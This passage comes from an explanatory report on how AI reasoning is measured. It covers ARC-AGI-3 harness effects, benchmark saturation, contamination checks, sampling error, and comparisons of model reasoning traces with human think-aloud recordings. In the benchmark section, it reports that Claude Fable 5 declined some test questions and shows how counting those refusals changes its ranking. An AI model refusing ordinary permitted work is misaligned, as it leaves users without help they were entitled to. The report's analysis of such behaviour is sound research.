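The harness determines what information a model keeps between moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and compresses the conversation when it becomes too long. In the lamp example, a model in the standard harness might write down that one switch lit the lamp, but not that this left only two possible rules. It would then have to work that out again on the next turn.

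The difference between the harnesses depended on how much Astra reasoned before each move.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, standard harness (%) | Score, provider's harness (%) | Cost, standard harness ($ thousand) | Cost, provider's harness ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
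| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

With the provider's harness, Astra did almost as well with no extra reasoning as with the maximum. With no extra reasoning, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the harness probably owed much of its benefit to keeping the earlier conversation. With the standard harness, the maximum setting performed best and cost the least.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% with the standard harness in May, and Astra scored 62.7% with it in September, so most of the rise from 0.43% to 99.9% did not require the provider's harness. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore too strong. Similar memory settings also did not have the same effect on an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retained reasoning and compression tripled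 GPT-5.6's scores, which had been low. Astra needed the provider's harness to reach nearly 100%, but the harness would not have been enough without a better model.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness treats all developers' models alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. The provider's harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built. It is also closer to the human test in one respect, because people remembered their earlier thoughts as they played.

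Other harnesses gave models help that people did not have. In one, Astra could write and run code, and for a maze game it built separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. People had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad, so ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together.

A harness designed for particular games can also make a model seem more generally capable than it is. Researchers at Duke University developed one while working with three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites this as a reason to keep specially built harnesses off the official leaderboard. They remain useful in the separate competition, which Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. ARC Prize (2026) describes the system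 that put Tufa Labs in the lead in June as a small open-source LLM that plays by writing and running Python code.

### What the results say about ability outside the games

The results show that an LLM can learn the rules and goal of an unfamiliar environment by exploring it, which was reasonable to doubt in early 2026. Oracle's finding that models explore poorly probably no longer holds in general, since a model that wasted its moves as o4-mini did could hardly finish new games with half as many actions as people. However, nobody has reported testing Astra on the Oracle boxes, and Oracle limits the model to a set number of turns, whereas a game lets it keep trying within a budget.

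ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra a general intelligence. The ARC Prize games are narrow in scope and format, and ARC Prize points out that their mechanics and goals are deterministic and closed-ended. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can learn what a key does from one observation. If the lamp in the earlier example gave a false result one time in ten, the two tests would both be right only 81% of the time, and a careful reasoner would have to repeat them. The games also don't change while the player thinks, and each level has a definite end. A person running a business or treating a patient has none of these advantages.

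Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, accepts that the result is impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says that building explicit models of the games is what he had argued AI systems should do. He says it is unknown how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems in open-ended real-world tasks. Training on many similar games could also have helped, as the organisers believe it did with the earlier puzzles. They tried to prevent this by making the hidden games harder than the public ones and giving them different mechanics.

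Astra also cost more per game than people did. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra needed fewer moves, but each move cost much more. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

### Reasoning with other agents

Another agent is harder to predict than an object such as a lamp because its behaviour may depend on what the model does. The game-strategy tasks in Oracle test a simple version of this prediction problem. For example, if the opposing program plays rock, paper and scissors in a fixed cycle, a model that notices the cycle can then win every round, while one that plays at random wins a third on average. In the harder tasks, the program's strategy changes during play. A model's score is its result divided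 by the best possible result.

A second practice game brought almost no improvement on these tasks. This suggests models were poor at using experience of an opponent, but the evidence is limited to models from 2025. The tasks also omit much of what makes other people hard to reason about, since the program does not try to work out what the model believes, bargain with it or mislead it. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what another agent knows and wants, needs separate tests.

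Dividing the work among several agents can help a system play a game. *Arcgentica*, a Symbolica AI harness described in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, uses one model as an organiser that never plays. The organiser gives tasks to other agents, which play the game and return short written summaries. This lets it keep track of the overall plan without filling its memory with thousands of grids. The system solved all three public games in the early trial, but success on public games is weak evidence of success on new ones, as the Duke harness showed.

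This arrangement depends on the quality of the summaries. If an agent finished a level believing that a click teleported its character, as Opus 4.7 did, it could report that false rule as fact. The organiser, with only the summary to go on, might plan the next level around the mistake. The organiser would do better to ask for the observations behind the rule or have a second agent try to disprove it.

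Earlier results also suggest that communication helps only when it adds a useful check or a sensible division of work. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse together than one alone on the Tower of Hanoi, while the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had a computer to check their proof. None of these cases isolates the effect of communication. To measure it, researchers would have to compare a team whose members exchange messages with one whose members work separately. Both teams would need the same models, observations and total computation, and would have to play games that neither has seen before.

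## Do higher benchmark scores show better reasoning?

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 100% in less than a year. That was unusually fast, but scores on many hard benchmarks soon climb so high that the test no longer separates the best models. Researchers call this saturation. Better reasoning can raise a score, but so can test questions in the training data, access to tools, more generous test settings or luck.

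### The benchmarks that companies report

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected the benchmark scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models up to August 2025. It sorted the benchmarks into seven types: commonsense and logical reasoning, mathematics, multimodal reasoning (mostly about images and video), programming, reading comprehension, general knowledge, and skills specific to LLMs, such as using tools and following instructions. It counted a benchmark as saturated if a model from at least one of the companies had reached 80% accuracy. Of the 52 benchmarks, 27 were saturated.

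Of those 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024. The remaining two, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, both test video understanding. Combining these shares with the listed release years gives the following counts.

| Released | Benchmarks | Passed 80% | Not passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| 2024 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 2025 | 18 | 3 | 15 |

Models had passed only half of the benchmarks from 2024, so Deveci and Ataman overstate the case when they write that models had already passed nearly all the benchmarks from before 2025. But older benchmarks were clearly more likely to have been passed, and Deveci and Ataman expected models to pass many of the remaining ones within one or two years.

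Most of the benchmarks that models had passed test mathematics, general knowledge, reading or common sense. Programming and the LLM-specific skills were harder. The list includes very little logic, because its only "commonsense and logical" benchmark is HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. None of the three companies reported scores on LogiQA or ReClor, which are built from logic exam questions.

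The 80% threshold is convenient but arbitrary. Guessing gives 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a score of 80% falls to about 73% after correction for chance, while the same score on a test with open answers needs no correction. A test can also stay useful long after a model passes 80%, since a rise to 98% cuts errors from one in five to one in fifty.

The companies' choice of tests is a bigger problem. Deveci and Ataman found that companies tended to stop reporting a benchmark once their models did well on it, and often reported different benchmarks from one another. This makes models hard to compare. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, one of the two new models led on 13 of the 15 lines in Anthropic's table, but several lines had no score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change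 is good enough to merge into a real project, Fable scored 49.1% at a very high effort setting and Carbon scored 41.1% at a medium one. Nobody can work out what Carbon would have scored at a higher setting, because more effort does not always help. Fable did worse at its maximum setting.

Even how testers score refusals can change a model's ranking. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer some test questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model ranked at or near the top when an older Claude model answered those questions in its place, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. If a model refuses 9 of 100 questions and gets 53 right, it scores 53% if refusals count as failures and 58% if they are excluded.

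### Humanity's Last Exam

Scores have since risen on one of the 25 tests that models had not passed. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced 2,500 questions by subject experts because LLMs already scored above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU. They intended the test to be the last broad academic exam with fixed answers. The best model in their paper scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

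The low starting point was partly deliberate. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which compares human and LLM reasoning, reports that the makers tested candidate questions on leading models to check their difficulty before experts reviewed them. This check lowers the scores of the models used in it. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 candidate questions, and whether one can answer a question is unrelated to whether the other can. If the makers keep only the 40 questions the first model gets wrong, it scores zero and the second scores about 60%. Some of the early rise in scores on such a test can therefore come from new models making different mistakes.

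The table also includes independent test results from Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* and figures from an online summary of Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview. The summary is also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Model | Score (%) | Tools | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in the 2025 paper | 8 | No | The benchmark's makers |
| Top of the public leaderboard, early 2026 | about 38 | Not given | *Watson & Holmes* |
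| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | No | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7 | Yes | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as fallback | 55.5 | Not given | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2 | Yes | Anthropic |

Fable 5.2 still scores below the 80% threshold, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists the exam among its legacy tests, along with GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the 2025 AIME. It now uses a refined version of the exam called HLE-Diamond.

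### Which ability, what setting, how judged?

In *Rethinking Benchmark Comparability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) count 18 reasoning benchmarks published in 2020 and 435 in 2025. They argue that scores are often not comparable across benchmarks, and describe each benchmark by its object, setting and evaluation. The *object* is the ability being tested, which may be symbolic, mathematical, knowledge-based or agentic reasoning (planning, using tools, writing code and working with other agents). The *setting* is where the questions came from and what the model may see and do. The *evaluation* is what counts as success, such as a correct final answer or correct steps. They find that current benchmarks mix too many different objects and that their settings are rarely justified.

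Humanity's Last Exam measures a mixture of skills and knowledge. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, reports that 45% of the exam's 2,158 text-only questions are mathematics and that the rest cover a wide range of subjects. A model could therefore gain 20 points by getting better at mathematics, by knowing more chemistry, or by doing some of both.

Mythos Preview scored 7.9 points higher with tools that let it search the web, open pages and run code, using up to 3 million tokens. Finding a fact online is a useful skill, but it is different from remembering the fact or deriving it. The rise from 8% to 74.2% therefore reflects a change of setting as well as a change of model. Without tools, the rise was from 8% to 56.8%, which is still very large.

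About a quarter of the text-only questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. Claude Opus 4.6 graded Mythos Preview's answers. The score depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning behind it.

The three questions do not produce a corrected score, but they do show which comparisons are fair.

### How much of a lead is luck?

Even with identical settings, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. If a model would get a share p of all similar questions right, its score on n of them has a standard error of

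√(p(1 − p)/n).

The two AIME papers each year have 30 questions in total. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/30) = 0.073, or about 7 points. Its score could easily be 73% or 87% on another 30 questions of the same kind. The standard error of the difference between two such models is √2 times larger, about 10 points, if their results are independent. A 5-point lead, or one and a half questions, is half that standard error. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 2.5 points would take about 500 questions.

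When two models answer the same questions, those that both get right or both get wrong don't show which model is better, so testers can look only at the questions where one is right and the other is wrong. Suppose that on a 30-question test, one model alone is right on three questions and the other alone is right on one. The first leads by 6.7 percentage points, but two equally good models would split four such questions at least that unevenly 62.5% of the time.

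DeepSeek averaged scores over 64 answers to each AIME question, which removes most of the random variation from token sampling, but the result still depends partly on which questions the examiners happened to write.

Some leaderboards report the uncertainty in their scores. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which test professional work, give Claude Sonnet 5.5 a score of 75.5% ± 4.7 on one set of tasks and Opus 5.5 a score of 73.5% ± 4.9, so the order of the two could easily be chance. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, so a score near 55% has a standard error of only 1 point. That is still larger than Claude Fable 5's 0.6-point lead over Claude Opus 5 in the independent tests, but chance can't explain a rise of nearly 50 points.

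### Contamination

A model may also score well because its training data contained the test questions or close copies of them. This problem, called contamination, is hard to avoid because people post, discuss and translate benchmarks online, and developers collect training text from the web.

Developers can search their training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. This catches exact copies but misses paraphrases, a limitation DeepSeek acknowledged in its filter for R1. Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they look in the model's output for signs that it was trained on the test. They may give it the first half of a question and check whether it completes the second half word for word.

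Another method uses the order of the questions. Researchers compute the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order and in 99 random shuffles. If the published order is arbitrary and the model has never seen the file, that order has only a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100. Ranking first is therefore evidence that the model has seen the file. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold.

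A third approach compares old questions with new ones of the same kind. For GSM1k (2024), researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems to match the difficulty of GSM8K. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Contamination had therefore raised some scores, but it explained only a small part of the best ones. LiveCodeBench keeps adding recent programming problems for the same reason. These comparisons are imperfect because new questions may be a little harder or easier than the old ones.

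Keeping the questions secret is safer, but it can conflict with how companies run their models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed the private questions.

A model with web access may also look up the answer during the test. For Mythos Preview's run with tools, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam. It then used Claude Opus 4.6 to check all the transcripts for signs that the model had found answers on such sites, and marked the confirmed cases wrong. The check relies on one Claude model to identify another's lookups, and it can't detect answers that Mythos Preview learned in training.

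### Changing the wording but not the logic

A model that has memorised an answer should fail when the numbers change. Suppose the problem about Janet's ducks is changed so that the ducks belong to Priya and lay 23 eggs instead of 16, with everything else the same. Priya has 23 − 3 − 4 = 16 eggs to sell and makes $32. A model that works through the problem will get this right, but one that recalls the original may still answer $18.

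Researchers at Apple applied this idea in GSM-Symbolic (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, then generated 50 versions of each. All the models did worse when only the numbers changed. When the researchers added a statement that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, accuracy fell by up to 65%. The models date from 2024 and earlier. Larger numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so some of the loss may be unrelated to memory.

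*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* calls this kind of weakness a robustness failure, meaning that performance looks adequate but is unstable under small changes. It cites many studies in which a model's answer changed when the information was reordered or reworded with the same logical content.

The newest test of this sort is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from November. It tests recent reasoning models on 544 elementary prompts in families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

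The top five of 18 models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and all the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4%. All five scored 100% when they had to succeed only once in several attempts, so they were able to solve the problems but did not do so reliably.

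Part of that fall comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer four questions in a row correctly only 88.5% of the time, even if all four have identical wording. To show that rewording itself lowers accuracy, a study has to compare reworded variants with repeats of the same question. The DeepMind team also kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. The failure rates therefore apply to questions that models sometimes get wrong, and would be lower for easy questions in general.

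Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. The remaining problem in the best models is therefore mostly with pictures, and seems quite different from the arithmetic failures of 2024.

### Can a base model fail at reasoning?

A wrong answer is evidence of poor reasoning only if the model was producing an answer to the question. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is doubtful for base models, which have learned only to predict text. They list more than 20 studies that used base models to draw conclusions about reasoning, including some conclusions about LLMs in general.

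Chan and colleagues note that even a good textbook contains wrong answers, followed by explanations of the mistake. A base model that sees "Question" and then "Answer" may therefore continue with a wrong option and explain why it is wrong. That is a good prediction of a textbook, but a program that reads only the first letter will record an error. They compare this with testing a tumour classifier on how well it guesses patients' gender. If it guesses worse for older patients, that doesn't show that classifiers of this type are biased about gender, because this one never learned to predict it.

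They also show that a model can seem logical by accident. The prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," validly leads to "Sam made dinner". A rule that ignores logic gives the same result by copying the name that has appeared only once and the words that followed it. If the second sentence is changed to "Sam made dinner", the copying rule produces "Ann had lunch", which does not follow, since Sam might have made dinner even if Ann had not had lunch.

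Chan and colleagues gave 7,600 prompts of each kind to 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the models usually produced what the copying rule predicts for both kinds. These models would have scored well on a logic test that used only the valid prompts. The experiment tested only base models, so it doesn't show whether further training corrects the mistake. People often make the same mistake.

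One objection is that developers now include worked solutions and instructions in the text that base models learn from, which blurs the distinction between this stage and later training. Chan and colleagues reply that this text still includes faulty reasoning, whereas later training selects correct responses. They accept that a base model's scores can help predict how well it will perform after further training. But the improvement in scores then reflects both better reasoning and a greater tendency to attempt the question.

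Their argument weakens conclusions drawn from a model's failures more than those drawn from its successes. Copying a name can't produce a sound solution to a competition problem, so a base model that writes such a solution has some relevant ability, even if it was never trained for that purpose. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the finding, from the Tsinghua experiments on reinforcement learning, that base models could solve hard problems within many attempts. The models' low accuracy on a single attempt is less informative, because some of the text they produced may not have been an attempt at a correct answer.

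### The case for general ability

Deveci and Ataman doubt that rising scores show general reasoning. They note that models often do well on one type of benchmark, then score lower when a harder one appears. They infer that apparent reasoning ability may depend more on test design and earlier exposure than on mastery. But a student who scores 95% in mathematics at school and 50% in the first year of university has not lost the ability to do mathematics. A harder test would lower scores whether or not the earlier progress was real, so the drop doesn't show whether the models' reasoning had improved.

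The more important comparison is between newer and older models on tests that neither has seen. If progress came only from memorised questions, the newer models' advantage should disappear on these tests, and it generally doesn't. Deveci and Ataman themselves found that when a model improved on one benchmark, it usually improved on others of the same type. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports more recent results. On RiemannBench, which covers research topics in mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34%, Mythos Preview 43% and Mythos 5 55%. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Opus 4.8 scored 96.7% and Mythos 5 99.8%. The proofs of open problems in 2026 also support the view that progress isn't only memorisation, because no answer existed to memorise.

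These results are not fully independent, since both tests are mathematics and the same training could improve both. Scores could also rise if models train on invented problems that resemble those in the test, which the organisers of ARC-AGI suspect happened with their puzzles. Methods for detecting contamination would miss this. Whether such training should count against a model depends on how far the skill carries over. Practising mathematics is clearly worthwhile if it leads to new theorems, whereas a model that practises grid puzzles and improves only at those has gained little of interest.

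The gains are therefore general in a limited sense. Models have improved across many new tests, most clearly where a program can check the answer, and neither luck nor leaked questions can explain this. Improvement varies by type of task, as the errors on simple pictures show, and a model with a high average score can still be unreliable on individual questions. Comparisons are most persuasive when old and new models attempt the same unseen tasks under the same conditions. ARC-AGI-3 comes close, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both played its hidden games in the standard harness, only four months apart.

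## How do the reasoning traces of models compare with those of people?

Researchers compare models' reasoning traces, the full text a model writes before it answers, with recordings of people thinking aloud, because benchmark scores show only how often a model is right. The largest comparison so far found almost the same kinds of step in both. People's reasoning tended to become visibly muddled when they went wrong, while models' wrong reasoning still read well. Other experiments show that a trace can omit what determined the answer, which limits what researchers can learn from these comparisons.

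### Why researchers read traces

Psychologists can't observe people's reasoning directly either, so they ask volunteers to say what they are thinking while solving a problem. This think-aloud method became less popular because transcribing and labelling the recordings took so much work that samples stayed small. Software can now do much of that work. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such software in *Scaling up the think-aloud method* to analyse the spoken reasoning of 640 people playing the Game of 24.

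Mondorf and Plank see a parallel between think-aloud studies and research on what LLMs write. Each of the four types of evaluation in their survey has its own weakness.

| Type of evaluation | What researchers examine | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion-based | Final answers and patterns of error | Easy to automate and repeat | Gives little insight into the process |
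| Rationale-based | The written trace | Gives a more detailed picture | Hard to automate and may need an expert |
| Interactive | Responses to follow-up questions and challenges | Adapts to the model | Expensive and hard to reproduce |
| Mechanistic | Attention patterns and activations | Researchers can intervene to test causes | Needs much computation and may not carry over to other models |

Reading a model's traces can reveal faults that don't show up in its score. In one surveyed study, Saparov and He translated each step of GPT-3's proofs into formal logic. Larger versions of the model were better at writing valid steps, but many of these steps did not help prove the conclusion, and the model struggled to recover from them.

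*Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) turns a trace into a graph whose edges show which steps support or contradict which others. Suppose a trace about Janet's ducks states the problem, works out the remaining eggs in two ways and concludes that both give nine. Its graph has four steps and four edges. The branching ratio, the share of steps that lead to more than one other step, is 1/4. The convergence ratio, the share that draw on more than one earlier step, is also 1/4. A trace that went straight from the problem to the answer would score zero on both. Xiong and colleagues found that such measures correlate strongly with accuracy. This doesn't show that branching causes success, since a model may explore more alternatives on problems it is already likely to solve.

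### The stages of R1's reasoning

R1 was the first highly capable reasoning model whose traces anyone could read. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* identifies four recurring stages, based on a reading of many of these traces, and uses GPT-4o to label the stages in 400 of them.

One example is R1's trace for a GSM8K problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. The trace first restates the problem (problem definition). It then works out that 2 + 1 = 3 in what the paper calls the bloom cycle, usually the longest part of a trace. Three reconstruction cycles then consider whether "half that much" could mean something else, and each reaches the same answer. The trace ends with a statement of confidence and the answer 3 (final decision).

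The paper calls this repeated checking of the same point rumination. On harder mathematics problems, R1 repeated more of its own phrases word for word and used a less varied vocabulary. In one problem, eight people sit around a table and three of them, including Pierre, want to sit together. R1 correctly began by treating the three as a block. The block and the other five people can sit in 5! = 120 ways, and the three friends can sit in 3! = 6 orders, which makes 720 seatings. R1 then tried fixing Pierre's seat and got 240, because it counted only the seatings with Pierre in the middle. It was still repeating that calculation in the thirteenth reconstruction, and by the twentieth it had a third answer, 480.

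According to *Thoughtology*, people often try a quick answer first and make a plan if the problem is hard, whereas R1 rarely gives a quick answer and plans as it goes. People also monitor how confident they are and change their approach accordingly. R1 often wrote that it was confident and then checked the same point again, which the paper presents as a reason to doubt that such statements reflect real monitoring. R1 wrote longer traces about sentences that people find hard to process, but it also repeated itself on simple ones.

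These habits may not be typical of reasoning models. DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1's training examples, which could explain why parts of its traces seem human. In a smaller follow-up, Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoned much like R1, but gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, followed a very different pattern.

### Twenty-eight elements of reasoning

*Thoughtology* compared R1 with descriptions of human reasoning in the psychological literature, not with recordings of people solving the same problems. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) collected such recordings for *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. The figures below come from a later revision of that paper and differ from those in the first version, which appeared in November 2025.

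They drew 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science research and arranged them in four groups. Their running example is a child building a Lego spaceship.

| Group | Elements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning invariants: properties that valid reasoning keeps throughout | 4, including logical coherence and compositionality (building complex ideas from simple ones) | The child doesn't believe both that a wing is stable and that it will collapse |
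| Metacognitive controls: choosing and monitoring an approach | 5: self-awareness, context awareness, strategy selection, goal management and evaluation | The child decides whether to plan first or build by trial and error |
| Representations: ways of arranging information | 7, including sequential, hierarchical, causal and spatial organisation | The child divides the ship into body, wings and cockpit |
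| Operations: actions that build, check or change those arrangements | 12, including verification, selective attention, forward chaining and backtracking | The child tests whether two bricks hold together |

Some of these are easy to confuse. Verification checks a single step, while evaluation judges whether the whole attempt is on track. Self-awareness is about what the reasoner knows and can do, while context awareness is about the circumstances, including other people. Forward chaining works from known facts towards the goal, while backward chaining starts at the goal and works back to what would have to be true.

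The study covers 192,212 traces from 18 models. Most of them (169,552) come from 16 text models that each solved 10,597 problems, and another 4,660 come from a model that reasons about audio. The remaining 18,000 are image traces from an existing dataset, much of it written from templates and refined by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so one of the 18 "models" is a collection of training examples. All 16 text models have open weights, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

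For the comparison with people, Li and colleagues wrote 30 problems that need no special expertise. Ten were story problems with a definite answer, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten asked for an analysis of a complicated case. Paid volunteers solved them aloud, producing 1,346 usable traces. Fifteen of the text models solved each problem once, producing 450 traces. The study's findings on how people and models differ are therefore based on these 450 model traces rather than the full 192,212.

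GPT-4.1 then scored every trace on every element, giving 0 if the element was absent, 1 if it was partly present and 2 if it was clearly present. Longer traces contain more elements, and the typical model trace had 475 words against 326 for people. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted each score s for the number of words w:

s′ = s × log 368 / log w,

where 368 is the median length of all the traces. The correction is mild. It turns a score of 1 into 0.96 for a trace of 475 words and 1.02 for one of 326.

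### Similar steps in different proportions

Models used every element that people used in their reasoning traces, and used 25 of the 28 more often. Sequential organisation (putting steps in order) scored 1.82 for models and 1.09 for people. People scored higher on context awareness (0.62 against 0.51) and self-awareness (0.86 against 0.80).

The models' lead may be partly due to people speaking their reasoning aloud, because people tend to leave well-practised steps unsaid. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the two elements on which people scored higher more notable. But the gap in self-awareness was small, at 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the choice of problems may have contributed to it. In one problem, "you" feel hurt because a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts. Unlike a model, a person can draw on their own friendships here. A volunteer explained that quick replies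 help them feel reassured, while Olmo-3-7B, an open model, reached much the same diagnosis but wrote about "the situation the user described".

### How wrong traces differ from right ones

The clearest difference between people and models appeared when their answers were wrong.

| Element (average score, 0 to 2) | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
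| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| Forward chaining | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluation | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

People's reasoning was much less coherent when they got the answer wrong, while models' reasoning was nearly as coherent as when they got it right. Metacognitive controls also made up more of people's wrong traces (25%) than of their right ones (17%), mainly because people commented more on themselves. Some said, for example, that they were not good at this type of problem, which a listener could take as a warning. Models' wrong traces gave a reader less warning because they contained less self-awareness than their right ones.

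A lack of checking was the best sign that a model's trace was wrong. The share of the trace used to verify individual steps was 71% lower in wrong traces than in right ones, and the share used to evaluate overall progress was 44% lower. People also checked less when they were wrong, but the drop was smaller.

These percentages are imprecise because the averages imply that models answered about 80% of the problems correctly, which leaves only about 90 wrong traces. The comparison also pools all three kinds of problem. Models check much less on case analyses than on story problems, so if more of their wrong answers were on case analyses, some of the 71% would be due to the kind of problem. The figure also doesn't show that more checking would have prevented the errors.

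GPT-4.1 also graded the answers. Where a problem had no single correct answer, it compared each response with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counted the response as correct if it was at least as good. Only 38% of the human traces passed. A spoken answer may lose this comparison because it rambles, which would explain some of the link between incoherence and error in people.

Another study found something similar without relying on judgements of correctness. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), a model continued the spoken reasoning of students using a tutoring program, and the researchers compared each continuation with what the student said next. They measured coherence by how closely a continuation resembled the words before it. The paper's subtitle describes the models as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident". Because the model's task was to imitate a learner,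 the result shows how well models simulate people and only indirectly how they reason.

### Problems without a fixed procedure

Li and colleagues call a problem ill-structured if its goals are vague and it has several possible solutions, as in a legal judgment or a moral dilemma. Both people and models used fewer elements on such problems, but their self-monitoring changed differently. The table shows how average scores changed from story problems to case analyses.

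| Element | Change in people | Change in models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Evaluation | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Verification | −0.16 | −0.76 |

The researchers conclude that people monitor themselves more when they are uncertain, while models do so when there is something they can check. The evidence for people is weaker, because two of the four measures fell and the rises in the others were slight. The researchers suggest that models learn to check mainly where a calculation can be repeated because developers train them with rewards for checkable answers. That fits the way DeepSeek trained R1, but the study did not compare models trained with and without such rewards.

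The order of the steps also mattered. In the large collection of model traces, forward chaining was the most common first step, opening 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and 45% of those on diagnosis problems. But the sequences most closely associated with success on both kinds began with selective attention, or picking out the relevant facts and constraints. Similarly, human experts are more likely than novices to identify the principles behind a problem before they start to solve it. On the ten story problems, however, successful traces by both people and models began with forward chaining.

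### Guiding models with successful sequences

If models have the right steps but use them at the wrong time, instructions about the order might help. Li and colleagues tested this with a method they call test-time reasoning guidance. For each type of problem, they extracted the sequence of up to seven elements most closely associated with correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each sequence into written instructions, which the researchers put before the question. For a dilemma, the instructions were to identify the conflicting values and constraints, then build up an account of the options, and finally examine the decisive details while checking for consistency.

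Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 50 problems of each of 11 types. The five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems, including 18.8 on dilemmas, and 5.3 points across all types. The middle five gained only 1.0 point overall, and the weakest five lost 3.6. DeepScaleR-1.5B, one of the smallest models, lost 13.1 points. They suggest that following a plan while solving a problem is demanding in itself, so weak models lose more from the distraction than they gain from the plan.

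The way the researchers chose the problems could have produced some of this pattern. For each model, they aimed to use 25 problems it had originally got right and 25 it had got wrong. If a model with an 80% chance of answering any question correctly tries those 50 again without guidance, its score will rise from 50% to about 80%. A model with a 20% chance would fall from 50% to about 20%. Comparing the guided answers with fresh unguided ones would remove this effect, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers collected any. The strongest group's unguided average was 59%, not 50%, which may mean that they did, or that these models had originally got fewer than 25 problems wrong.

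On dilemmas, guided answers may have scored better partly because they resembled Claude's, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the guidance and the reference answers. Testing equally long instructions with the elements in a different order would show how much the order itself contributes.

### Which elements do researchers study?

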